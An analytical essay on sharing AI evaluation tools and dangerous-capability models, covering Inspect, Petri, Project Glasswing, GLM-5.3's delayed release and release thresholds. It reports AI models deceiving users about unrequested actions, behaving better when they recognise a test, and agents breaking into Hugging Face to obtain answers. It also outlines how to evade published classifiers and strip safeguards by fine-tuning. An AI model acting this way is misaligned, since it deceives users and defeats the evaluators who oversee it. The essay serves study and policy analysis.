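UK AISI published Inspect, a program for testing AI models, in May 2024. A researcher defines the tasks, and Inspect runs them on a model, scores the results and keeps detailed logs. A companion collection offers more than 200 ready-made tests. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo Research, which also tests models, tried Inspect for three months, then abandoned its own software. Apollo said Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves". METR has built its testing platform on Inspect, and other governments have adopted it. These adoptions are better evidence of use than a download count, because an organisation doesn't replace its main software without good reason.

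The Engineering Playbook, which AISI released in 2026, covers what testers need alongside Inspect. It explains how to isolate untrusted code, keep records of requests to model providers and host the largest open-weight models. The Playbook had no record of use when AISI announced it, so its value was still unproven.

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and built it on Inspect, according to The Decoder. Petri uses one AI model to test another. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, and an "auditor" model plays the user and simulates any tools the tested model tries to use. A "judge" model reads the conversation and scores it for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and AISI made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

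Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) compares leading models on 181 scenarios, each run by two auditors, with three judges scoring each conversation. Grok 4 deceived users unusually often. It would do something nobody had asked for and then misdescribe it when questioned. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best. The use of judges from Google and OpenAI makes that result more credible, but Anthropic still chose the scenarios. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that no AI company would control the tool. Meridian Labs now develops it with AISI.

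Both tools have clearly saved evaluators work and made it easier to compare models. It is harder to show that they have made any model safer, because a developer would have to change or withhold a model in response to a result. Newer models did better than older ones on most of Petri's measures, but their developers may have improved them for other reasons. Apollo had working software before Inspect, so it gained months of engineering time, but an organisation that couldn't have built its own would gain more.

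### Tests as training material

A capability test can help people train the ability it measures. DeepSeek trained R1 on problems whose answers a program could check, and many tests consist of such problems. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, calls tests and training environments "two sides of the same coin", because a developer can use the score as a reward. A realistic hacking test could therefore help someone train a model to hack better.

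In the forum thread *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?*, a contributor to WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge useful for weapons, worries that someone could use it to make a model better at bioweapons. Another argument in the thread is that a test may cover too little of its field to be much use for training. That is reassuring about a short list of questions, which would mostly teach a model those answers, but less so about a simulated company network, where a model could practise thousands of attacks and receive a score for each.

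BlueDot sees publishing good tests of fact-checking, or of spotting coordinated fake accounts, as an opportunity, because AI companies may train their models to do well on them.

*Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on about half of safety tests correlated closely with a model's overall capability. More capable models did better on truthfulness and worse on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Scores for bias depended much less on capability. These correlations suggest that a developer could raise its truthfulness score simply by building a more capable model, so a higher score is weak evidence of extra work on safety. They don't show that publishing a truthfulness test speeds up AI progress.

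Another problem with tests of behaviour is that models may behave better when they recognise a test. To make Petri's scenarios more realistic, Anthropic's researchers rewrote the instructions and added a classifier that sent implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting. Among Claude models, the new instructions alone reduced the rate at which models recognised a test by 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. The researchers counted only cases in which a model said that it suspected a test, so the true rate of recognition could have been higher.

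The added realism made some opportunities to misbehave so subtle that models missed them, so a model could look better behaved than it was.

A model may also try to steal the answers. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* gives this as the reason OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Evaluators can reduce these problems by publishing the testing software and keeping some of the questions secret. Petri suits this approach because anyone can write new scenarios for it. But outsiders can't fully check a score that depends on secret questions.

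### Finding flaws and fixing them

A program that finds flaws in open-source software works equally well for the software's maintainers and for attackers. Maintainers benefit only if they have time to deal with what it finds. In a podcast from OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, the makers of the tool Kusari Inspector discuss maintainers overwhelmed by low-quality AI reports.

Suppose a tool produces 100 reports, only 10 of which describe real flaws, and each report takes two hours to check. Maintainers would spend 20 hours for every real flaw they find. A better tool that removed 81 of the 90 false alarms would cut that to less than four hours, which could decide whether the tool is useful to a project run by two volunteers.

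Accuracy helps attackers too, because a good way to confirm a flaw is to write a test that triggers it, and that test can be the first step towards an exploit. A tool that writes a fix and checks that the program still works is much less useful to an attacker, who has no reason to repair the software. Developers can therefore share repair tools more safely than discovery tools, although maintainers still need some way to find the flaws.

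Developers may also misjudge how much a flaw-finding tool would help attackers. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) points out that tests based on published flaws measure how well a model uses known material. The model may have seen the flaw in training or be able to look it up. Such a test can't show whether the tool would find unknown flaws, which matter most to both attackers and defenders.

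### Making models obey

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Some researchers worked on this method as a first step towards making advanced AI safe, but it also made chatbots easier to sell. Critics think it helped to start the commercial race that followed ChatGPT. Defenders reply that companies would soon have developed the method anyway, or got similar results by training models on examples of good conversations. If they are right, L was short, and publishing the method did little to speed up the race but also little for safety.

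An obedient model is also useful to people with bad aims. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that a would-be dictator couldn't do much with an advanced AI that nobody could control. Methods that make AI controllable may therefore increase the risk of catastrophic misuse while reducing the risk that the AI itself turns against people. Robustness research may be an exception, because it aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when someone tries to trick it, without giving the model new goals. But a robust model with bad goals would be harder to correct.

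Censors already use similar methods. Ball and Hackemann (2026) describe several cases in *Position*. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Developers can use the same training to make a model refuse to explain bomb-making. Journalists also saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had caught it.

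Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop, because models without safeguards can also hurt people. They propose independent audits, better tests for censorship and more competition between models. They also consider the objection that governments have other ways to censor AI, such as banning foreign models. This is true, but better classifiers can make censorship much easier to maintain because they irritate the public less. For example, if there are 10 million harmless conversations a day, a crude filter that wrongly blocks 2% of them annoys users 200,000 times, while a filter with an error rate of 0.1% does so only 10,000 times.

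Publishing a classifier also lets people practise evading it. If each rewording of a forbidden request has a 1% chance of getting through, someone with their own copy who tries 300 versions has a 95% chance of finding one that works. On a service that closes the account after ten attempts, the chance is about 10%. A provider can reduce this risk by training a private version of the public classifier, though some tricks will probably work on both.

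Anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch its filter off, so they don't need to evade it. Casper and colleagues still think it can be very valuable to release filters alongside such models. A school or business could use one, for example.

Interpretability tools raise a similar concern, because people can use them to change a model as well as to study it. A researcher might find the internal activity that makes a model refuse a request and check how reliable it is, while someone else could suppress that activity. But suppressing it requires access to the model's internals, and people who have the weights can already remove refusals by fine-tuning. Current interpretability tools therefore probably add little to misuse. That could change if developers learned to use them to build much more capable models.

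### Judging a tool before sharing it

Nielsen thinks it is often unclear whether a technology is defensive. A missile shield protects a country, but might also make it more willing to strike first. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies to promote included superintelligence, partly because it could help people defend against dangerous nanotechnology. Few people who worry about AI would put superintelligence on such a list today. Nielsen recommends that diverse, independent evaluators regularly reassess which technologies are defensive.

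Researchers have a reason to judge their own work favorably. A commenter on the forum post *A note about differential technological development* warns that the supposed safety benefits lie mostly in the future, so people can reach whatever conclusion they like. An owner who wants to share a tool should therefore rely as much as possible on evidence that others can check.

One factor is who needs the tool. A laboratory that tests dozens of models needs software to run and record the tests, while a criminal with one model can just try it. A tool that finds software flaws is a harder case because attackers need it as much as maintainers do.

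The answer also depends on how much the tool adds to general capability. A developer could measure this by training one model with the tool and another without it, then comparing their scores across many subjects. Logging software would not change the scores, but a large set of realistic, automatically scored tasks might.

The owner should also ask whether the tool still works when an adversary knows all about it. Good encryption does, because its security depends on keeping the key secret, not the method. A fixed list of test questions stops working once an adversary has seen it, and when the test is of a model's behaviour, the adversary may be the model itself.

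| Artifact | Who needs it | What it adds to general capability | Does it still work if an adversary knows it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing software such as Inspect | Mostly evaluators and developers | Little by itself | Yes |
| Published test questions | Evaluators, and developers who want higher scores | Little for a short quiz, possibly a lot for realistic tasks | Poorly, once models have trained on them |
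| Flaw-finder | Maintainers and attackers | Depends on the AI model inside it | Yes, for both sides |
| Tool that writes fixes | Mostly maintainers | Depends on the AI model inside it | Yes, once users install the fixes |
| Misuse classifier | Providers, but also censors | Little | Partly, since attackers can practise on it |
| Interpretability tool | Researchers, and people who want to remove safeguards | Probably little so far | Mostly |
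| Method for making models obey | Nearly all developers, including those working for censors | Makes models more useful and easier to sell | Varies, since users can get around some methods |
| Incident records | Researchers, regulators and developers | Almost nothing | Yes |

Incident records meet every criterion well. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) lists several public collections, including the AI Incident Database and an automated monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. An attacker could learn from a detailed account of a successful attack, but editors can leave out the instructions. The effect of these records is hard to measure, because an accident that a developer avoids after reading one leaves no evidence. The records also miss most misuse of private copies.

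## Limited, delayed and conditional release

When both attackers and defenders want an artifact, its owner can share it with only some people, wait before sharing it, or attach conditions to its use. Any of these choices can turn a harmful release into a beneficial one. The table applies the earlier formula to a model that is very good at hacking, with invented monthly figures for the benefit of ordinary use (b), the harm from misuse (h) and the harm that defenders prevent (s).

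| How the owner shares the model | b | h | s | Net effect per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights at once | 5 | 20 | 8 | −7 |
| Gives selected defenders access through a service | 1 | 1 | 6 | +6 |
| Gives everyone access through a monitored service | 4 | 5 | 4 | +3 |
| Publishes the weights after defenders have prepared | 5 | 9 | 6 | +2 |

The delayed release does good only because defenders have used the wait to repair their software, which cuts the harm from 20 to 9. If they had found thousands of flaws but fixed hardly any, the harm would still be close to 20 and publication would do more harm than good.

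### Structured access

Toby Shevlane set out the case for limited access in a 2022 paper, *Structured access*. Under this approach, the developer lets people use an AI system, usually over the internet, without giving them a copy. The developer has to restrict what people can do with the system and stop them from getting around the restrictions by altering or rebuilding it. Developers can do both fairly well by running the system on their own computers, although users may be able to imitate it by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Offering the system for download under a licence that forbids hacking achieves neither.

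Restrictions can differ between users. In *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, Todd describes how Anthropic sorted security professionals into three tiers in October 2026. Defense Access is for work such as investigating break-ins and checking reported flaws. Red Team Access also allows authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, but still blocks ransomware and physical damage. Specialized Access has the fewest restrictions and is for organisations that test power grids, aircraft or bank transfers. The US government helps Anthropic review applicants for this tier.

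Anthropic tested the tiers on simulated multi-stage attacks. The ordinary public model refused the first request every time. Defense Access blocked 46 of 50 attempts. Red Team Access blocked none, and the model completed 34 of 50, as many as it did with no safeguards. So with Red Team Access, safety depends almost entirely on whom Anthropic approves and how well it monitors them. Approval takes a few days for Defense Access and a few weeks for Red Team Access, which is too slow for a company responding to a break-in, as Hugging Face was in July.

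Staged release widens access in steps, so the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans before it publishes the weights. Casper and colleagues consider this the main advantage. They compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. When outsiders found that an update to the closed model GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over three million times a month.

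### What Project Glasswing bought

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, because it thought no company had safeguards strong enough for a public release of a model like Mythos Preview. It gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that most of them each found hundreds of serious flaws in the first month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

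Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, with a focus on sectors such as power, water and health care, according to a summary of its *Expanding Project Glasswing*. Between April and July, partners who answered a survey found at least 129,000 verified flaws. Fewer than half of these partners disclosed how many they had fixed, so there is no public total for fixes.

The record is more complete for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had listed 37,966 possible flaws on its public dashboard and reported 5,087 of them to 680 projects. The projects had fixed 629, about one in eight of the reported flaws and one in sixty of those listed. In May, projects had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, or one in seven, and Anthropic expected many more fixes soon. The share of reported flaws that were fixed has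 not risen since, though the November figure includes minor flaws and many recent reports.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, gives a lower figure. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes in the detailed ledger behind Anthropic's dashboard. That ledger covers only open-source findings, and Anthropic updates it rarely and in bulk. The whole project has led to more fixes than that, since Mozilla alone fixed 271, but Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) presents 217 as the project's total.

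VulnCheck's criticism of the reports' quality is more convincing. Among flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). The maintainers of curl, which many other programs use to transfer data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service. They confirmed six, all of low severity, and had not yet assessed the rest.

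Some of the flaws would also have come to light without Mythos Preview. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers could already find many of them by other means, and the ledger lists more than 1,600 findings as duplicates. The model therefore deserves less credit, and leaving known flaws unfixed is risky because attackers may rediscover them too.

VulnCheck found evidence of real attacks on only 2 of the 442 published flaws it could trace to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. VulnCheck may be right, but the figure covers only published flaws, which often come with a fix. It doesn't show what would have happened if criminals had been the first to search for flaws with Mythos Preview.

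Glasswing seems to have helped most where the people who received the model also owned the software. Businesses using another Anthropic tool, which ran on the weaker, publicly available Opus 4.7, fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks because they were repairing their own code. Volunteers who maintain open-source projects had to deal with reports from strangers. They took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Another programmer would have helped these projects more than access to a better tool for finding flaws.

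### What two weeks bought for GLM-5.3

Z.ai gave defenders a much shorter head start. It announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and let vetted security partners test it in controlled settings. It published the weights on August 28, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum*. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI as saying he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

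Z.ai used the time to test the model and strengthen its refusals. It also opened a public ledger of flaws its models had found in 269 open-source projects. But if a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix, a project that got a report on the first day would have finished the fix just as the weights came out, and its users would still have had to install it. According to Axios, Z.ai conceded that it could not control how people changed the model after its release. The stronger refusals therefore protect mainly against people who don't know how to remove them or find a copy of the model without them.

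The two-week delay in releasing the weights did very little harm to ordinary users, but it probably achieved little except as a precedent for longer delays. Anthropic restricted access for five months, which gave defenders far more time, including time to prepare for GLM-5.3 itself.

The two companies excluded much the same people, but for very different lengths of time. Glasswing at first excluded nearly everyone, including small security firms, most hospitals and independent researchers, and many of them still have to apply for access. Z.ai excluded the same kinds of people for two weeks, then gave everyone access. A technician at a clinic in Nairobi can now use GLM-5.3 to search the clinic's software for flaws without asking permission, and so can a criminal who wants to break into it.

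### Preparing before the capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's appearance in the best models and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

Toner notes that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while reaching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A government can therefore monitor the best models by watching a few companies with enormous computing centres, but to keep terrorists from getting a particular ability, such as help with hacking a power grid, it has to watch more and more people as the cost falls. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year, until even the traces in the soil would put anyone with a large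 plot of land under suspicion.

Preparation has to happen within the buffer because it loses much of its value afterwards. In software, for example, defenders got access to Mythos Preview 143 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Suppose that checking a flaw takes 60 days, writing the fix 14 and getting users to install it 30. That is 104 days in total, so only flaws found in the first 39 days would be patched before attackers had the model. If checking took 10 days, flaws found in the first 89 days would be patched in time.

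Checking is the slow step for Anthropic. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of its open-source findings, and about 28,000 more had been neither reviewed nor sent straight to maintainers. Even if the firms had done all their reviews in the seven months since April, they would need more than two years to review the rest at the same pace. Anthropic plans to shorten the period before it discloses serious flaws to 30 days in January 2027, compared with the usual 90, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). This may push large companies to act faster, but a project with two volunteers would have less time to fix its flaws before attackers could read about them.

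Much of the useful preparation doesn't involve AI. Toner suggests teaching the operators of power and water systems what to expect, and planning how to recover from a large attack. For biology, the suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, storing protective equipment and developing antivirals that work against many viruses. Such projects can take years, so they have to start before a model has the dangerous ability. Toner therefore also wants better forecasts, which lengthen the buffer by starting it earlier. Delaying open releases lengthens it by ending it later, and Toner supports such delays but opposes an indefinite ban.

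*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as more developers can build it, and that the controls obstruct good uses as well as bad ones. It therefore urges more work on adapting society to AI.

Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. Several new threats could arrive at once, or someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. In the second case there would be no buffer, because attackers would already have the weights. Toner also doesn't expect adaptation to work as well against AI that escapes human control, a problem people have no experience with.

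### Safeguards that survive a download

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make the safeguards in a model hard to remove, so that its developer can publish the weights more safely. In one approach, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model to restore a dangerous ability, then adjusts the weights so that the attack fails or takes much longer. Ideally, removing a safeguard would cost nearly as much as training a new model.

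Current methods fall far short of that. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples brought back dangerous knowledge that leading "unlearning" methods had hidden rather than erased. Even when unlearning works, a user can supply the missing information in the prompt. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data holds up better, but it works poorly for hacking, because defending a program takes much of the same knowledge as attacking it.

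Tests of these safeguards can also make them look more durable than they are. A safeguard may survive the few kinds of fine-tuning its developer tries, but an attacker can try many others or edit the weights directly. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so tamper resistance can at best make safeguards laborious to remove.

Making safeguards more expensive to remove would help less if attackers shared their work. If removing a safeguard cost $100,000 and everyone had to do it separately, few criminals would bother. But if one group paid and published the result, and 10,000 people downloaded it, the cost would be $10 per person. People have already altered thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards. Raising the cost of removal would still delay the first altered copy.

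Other researchers have tried to confine selected abilities to a separate part of the model, which the developer can leave out of the release. This has worked only in small models so far. Another approach is to encrypt the weights so that they run only on authorised chips, but nobody has demonstrated this at the scale of the leading models.

### Why open weights need stricter thresholds

Because safeguards may not last, the framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 sets stricter limits for open weights than for closed models. Tse and colleagues judge the risk of a release along four dimensions:

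- **Deployment environment:** where people use the model, under what rules and with what oversight. Anyone can put an open model to work in a hospital or a bank without telling the developer.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, including criminals, careless operators and faults in the model itself. A developer can't admit some users of open weights and exclude others.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do without its safeguards. For open weights, this means the most that a well-funded group could get out of the model by altering it.
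- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

The environment, the threats and the capability together determine how much danger a release creates. A release crosses the threshold when that danger exceeds what a society's resilience allows it to absorb.

The same ability can be acceptable in a closed model but not in an open one. Suppose a model with no safeguards would enable 50 serious attacks a month, and society can cope with 10. If the provider's filters and monitoring stop 90% of attacks, the closed version enables 5 and is acceptable. The open version, without those safeguards, enables all 50. An acceptable open model would have to be weak enough to enable no more than 10.

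Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A green model is acceptable even in its most dangerous altered form, so the developer can publish the weights. For a yellow model, the developer should use a staged release, approved users or a service. A red model has crossed a line such as giving serious help with biological weapons, and the developer should suspend the release. The framework has no numerical limits for open weights. Developers are asked to weigh all four dimensions together, which leaves a lot to the judgement of a company that wants to release its model. Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as an example of staged access but don't say which zone it belonged in.

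Resilience is also difficult to apply because it varies widely between places. A country whose hospitals update their software every day might reasonably consider a model green, but the developer can't stop the weights from also reaching countries whose hospitals update once a year. A developer who takes the framework seriously would have to consider the least prepared places.

The framework also recommends lighter checks for models well below the best closed ones. This is hard to reconcile with Toner's point about fixed levels of ability. A model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview may be well below the best closed models by 2028, but it will be no less dangerous to a hospital that still runs the software of 2026. The red lines can prevent developers from checking such a model too lightly only if they apply regardless of how good the best closed models have become.

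### What export controls and bans can reach

Governments can make restrictions compulsory, but they have much less power over a model once its weights are public. The table lists what different laws could do.

| Legal measure | What it can reach | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing strong weights | Developers in that country, before release | Developers abroad, leaks and theft |
| Order to remove a model from download sites | The best-known sites, which most people use | Existing copies, renamed versions and sites abroad |
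| Identity checks by companies that rent out chips or host models | People who need rented hardware for a large model | Anyone with enough chips of their own |
| Ban on using a foreign model | Businesses and public bodies that obey the law | Criminals and foreign governments |
| Export controls on advanced chips | Companies that want to train the largest models | People who need only a few chips to run a finished one |

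A ban on use can make the balance worse. The invented hacking model's public weights have a net effect of −7 a month. If 95% of lawful users and defenders obeyed the ban but only 5% of criminals did, most of the benefit and averted harm would be lost while almost all the misuse continued, and the net effect would fall to about −18. The loss would be smaller if lawful users could switch to an equally good closed service.

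Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on securing government and private systems. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* explains why nuclear controls are a poor precedent. They took decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation, and they were partly enforceable because a weapon needs enriched uranium. Copying a file of model weights requires no comparable material, although training the next leading model still takes a very large number of chips.

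These arguments count heavily against trying to recall a published model or contain an ability forever, but less against delaying publication. A government can tell a developer in its territory to wait six months, and the delay is most useful when no one abroad is about to publish an equivalent model.

By that standard, the United States has limited power over today's strongest open weights, because Chinese companies make them. Its June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 concerned closed models. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. But a ban on American releases would leave the Chinese models Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 available to everyone.

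China could do more, because it can act before its companies publish. Its October draft of export controls would let Beijing hold back the most advanced weights, though companies were still getting clearance for open releases later that month. Raschka's measurements put the best American open model nearly four months further behind the closed frontier than the best Chinese one. If Beijing stopped its companies from publishing, everyone, including attackers, might therefore wait about four months longer for each new level of ability. That would give Washington more time to prepare, though it can't impose the delay itself.

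### Who chooses the recipients

Critics usually object that limited release favours large companies. The developer chooses who gets the best tools, and the obvious candidates are other big companies. If a large browser maker can repair hundreds of flaws that a small rival can't find, customers have a new reason to choose the large company's browser. The developer also gains, because every defender who needs the model has to become its customer and, for now, let it keep records of what they do.

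The developer also controls much of the evidence. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and complains that Anthropic asked people to trust it without releasing details.

Anthropic has a fair reply to the complaint about details, since publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. As a partial solution, it publishes a hash for each finding in its ledger. The hash is a string of characters calculated from the details, so when Anthropic reveals them later, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that they haven't been changed. This proves that a finding existed in that form, but not that it was serious.

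Defenders of Glasswing's choice of partners can point out that billions of people use the partners' software, so a repair by one large company protects many small ones. Anthropic has also widened access by letting regional hospitals, town utilities, open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of finding flaws apply for Defense Access. Open weights would still leave large companies with an advantage, because they have more chips and more engineers to act on what a model finds.

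None of this removes the conflict of interest, because a developer that profits from scarcity still has a reason to keep access limited for longer than safety requires. An independent panel could choose the recipients by published criteria and hear appeals, which would help small applicants in particular. Letting a government choose would solve the commercial problem, but officials would then decide which companies and countries may defend themselves with the best tools.

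The objection is much stronger against a permanent restriction than against a temporary one. Glasswing's partners gained an advantage from five months of privileged access, but their smaller rivals then got a model nearly as good, GLM-5.3. A restriction on a pathogen dataset might have to last for decades, so fair rules for choosing the recipients would matter far more.

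## What research could settle the question

Many of the numbers behind these choices, such as how much harm a delay prevents, are still guesses. Cottier ended the 2022 study with a long list of questions for other researchers. Rethink Priorities' *Conclusion and Bibliography for “Understanding the diffusion of large language models”* shortens the list to six topics. Cottier wanted to start with the proposed limits on datasets and insights, and suggested spending at least two days on whether structured access to datasets was technically feasible. Cottier put the biggest question, how large and how likely the benefits and harms of diffusion are, near the end of the list and didn't suggest how long it might take. The table covers the questions that matter most for the net effect.

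| Cottier's question | Status in late 2026 | What later work has found | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large and likely are the main benefits and harms? | Partly answered | Rough savings from open models; tests of AI in hacking and biology | The chance of a catastrophe |
| How can people increase the benefits and reduce the harms? | Partly answered | Early access helped some defenders; data filtering removes some dangerous knowledge | A comparison of release policies by the harm that followed |
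| What role do theft and leaks play? | Mostly left alone | LLaMA leaked in about a week | How often theft happens, and what thieves do with the weights |
| Do followers save much by copying? | Partly answered | AI agents rebuilt simple biological tools for tens of dollars | How much copying saves a developer of the largest models |
| Do running costs limit the spread? | Partly answered | Few people can run the largest open models, but hosting companies sell access cheaply | Whether this will hold for transformative AI |
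| Are limits on datasets and insights feasible? | Partly answered for datasets, left alone for insights | A proposal for five levels of pathogen data | A trial of structured access with real users |

Even everyday harms are hard to count. Many cases of AI-assisted scams, blackmail and fake intimate images are on record, but Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are.

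Theft is harder still to study, because a successful thief has no reason to announce it and the victim may not know. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* combines theft, leaks, distillation and foreign releases into a single rate at which attackers get an equivalent model. If the routes are independent, their rates add up, and the average wait is one divided by the total. Suppose the rate is 0.2 a year for theft and 1 a year for the other routes together. The average wait is then 10 months, and perfect security against theft would add only two. If the rate for theft is instead 2 a year, the wait is four months, and perfect security would add eight. Without a separate estimate for theft, a developer can't tell how much delay better security would add.

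### Comparing harm before and after a release

A study that measured GLM-5.3's harm by the rise in serious software flaws reported each month would be misleading if it used 2025 as its baseline. The monthly count had already risen sharply before Z.ai published the model's weights on August 28, 2026. Epoch AI counted about 1,550 high- and critical-severity flaws published by 21 notable organisations in June and about 2,500 in July, when nobody outside Z.ai and its partners could download GLM-5.3. The July figure was five times the monthly record from before the announcement of Mythos Preview.

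Even a rise that began on the right day could have several causes. They should leave different traces:

| Cause of the rise in reported flaws | Number of flaws attackers exploit | Share already under attack when published | Where and when the rise appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders search with a closed model | Same or lower | Falls | In the software of those with access, once they get it |
| Defenders search with the open model | Same or lower | Falls | In all kinds of software, after the weights come out |
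| Attackers use the open model | Higher | Rises | In all kinds of software, after the weights come out |
| Attackers use a closed model | Higher | Rises | After that model's release |
| More people search with older tools | About the same | Falls | Gradually |

The result also depends on what the researcher counts. According to Aspen Digital, Anthropic's open-source scan had found 23,019 flaws, including 1,587 confirmed serious ones, but had led to only 75 fixes by late May. Only the number of fixes measures any gain in safety, because the total number of flaws found reflects how hard Anthropic searched.

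Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, avoids several of these problems by using a comparison group. Thirteen large American organisations got early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, while Anthropic's terms barred Chinese firms from all its models. Mosk compared how the number of published flaws changed in each group. If the count rose from 100 to 250 in the group with access and from 50 to 60 in the other, for example, access would have roughly doubled the count, because 2.5 divided by 1.2 is about 2.1.

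The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they published, relative to the Chinese firms, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The number of flaws attackers exploited did not change. The share exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, but much of that fall comes from the increase in published flaws. If published flaws rise 2.5-fold and the number exploited stays the same, the share falls by 60% even if no attacks were prevented. Mosk's results are therefore good evidence that publishing the extra flaws didn't lead to more attacks, but weaker evidence that finding them prevented any.

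Mosk also checked the comparison by using a pretend launch date one year earlier, which produced no effect, and found no sign that China had tightened its disclosure rules in 2026. However, outside researchers who had specialised in the Glasswing firms' code moved on to other companies' code. If some of them found flaws in Chinese products, the comparison group's count rose too, and the estimate is slightly too low. Mosk also couldn't see whether users installed the fixes.

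This design gives an estimate of what defenders gain from limited access to a closed model. It doesn't work for open weights, because everyone can download them on the same day, leaving no group without access. A researcher could instead compare types of flaw. AI is especially good at finding memory errors, which are easy to confirm because they make a program crash, whereas no automatic test can confirm a missing permission check. If attackers were using GLM-5.3, their exploitation of memory errors should have risen faster after August 28 than exploitation of missing permission checks.

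The difference would estimate how many extra flaws attackers exploited each month, after subtracting any that defenders closed in time. The study's main weakness is that closed models are good at memory errors too, and GPT-6 Astra became public within two months of GLM-5.3's release. The study would also cover only the ten weeks before the next similar open model. If attackers normally exploited 100 memory errors a month, chance alone could move the ten-week total by about 30 in either direction, so the study would probably miss a rise of less than 13%.

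### Tracing attacks to a model

Investigators could separate open from closed models more directly if they knew which model had carried out an attack. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, try to identify the model using honeypots, decoy computers that attackers mistake for real ones. Before an AI agent can collect the decoy's fake passwords, it has to write something, such as a record of the change it wants to make. Models differ in their wording and the details they include, so a program can compare the text with samples from known models. The decoy's connection procedure also includes a request for the agent to name its model.

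Together, these clues identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. Even when the researchers told agents to give a false name, their writing still helped to identify them. Researchers could therefore use a large network of decoys to estimate what share of AI-run attacks used open-weight models, and to check whether that share rose after a release.

The method's main weakness is that it picks the closest match from a list of known models, so it would probably attribute an attack by a new model to the wrong one. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports 98% accuracy in attributing conversations, but among only six models, and its method has the same limitation. Attackers may also learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a hacking agent that identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions listed the warning signs, compared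 with 19% without the list.

Police can also find evidence on computers they seize from suspects. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) examines the traces left by three popular programs for running models at home, aiming to recover the model, its settings and the exact prompts. Such evidence could settle individual cases, but the people police catch may be less skilled than those who avoid being caught.

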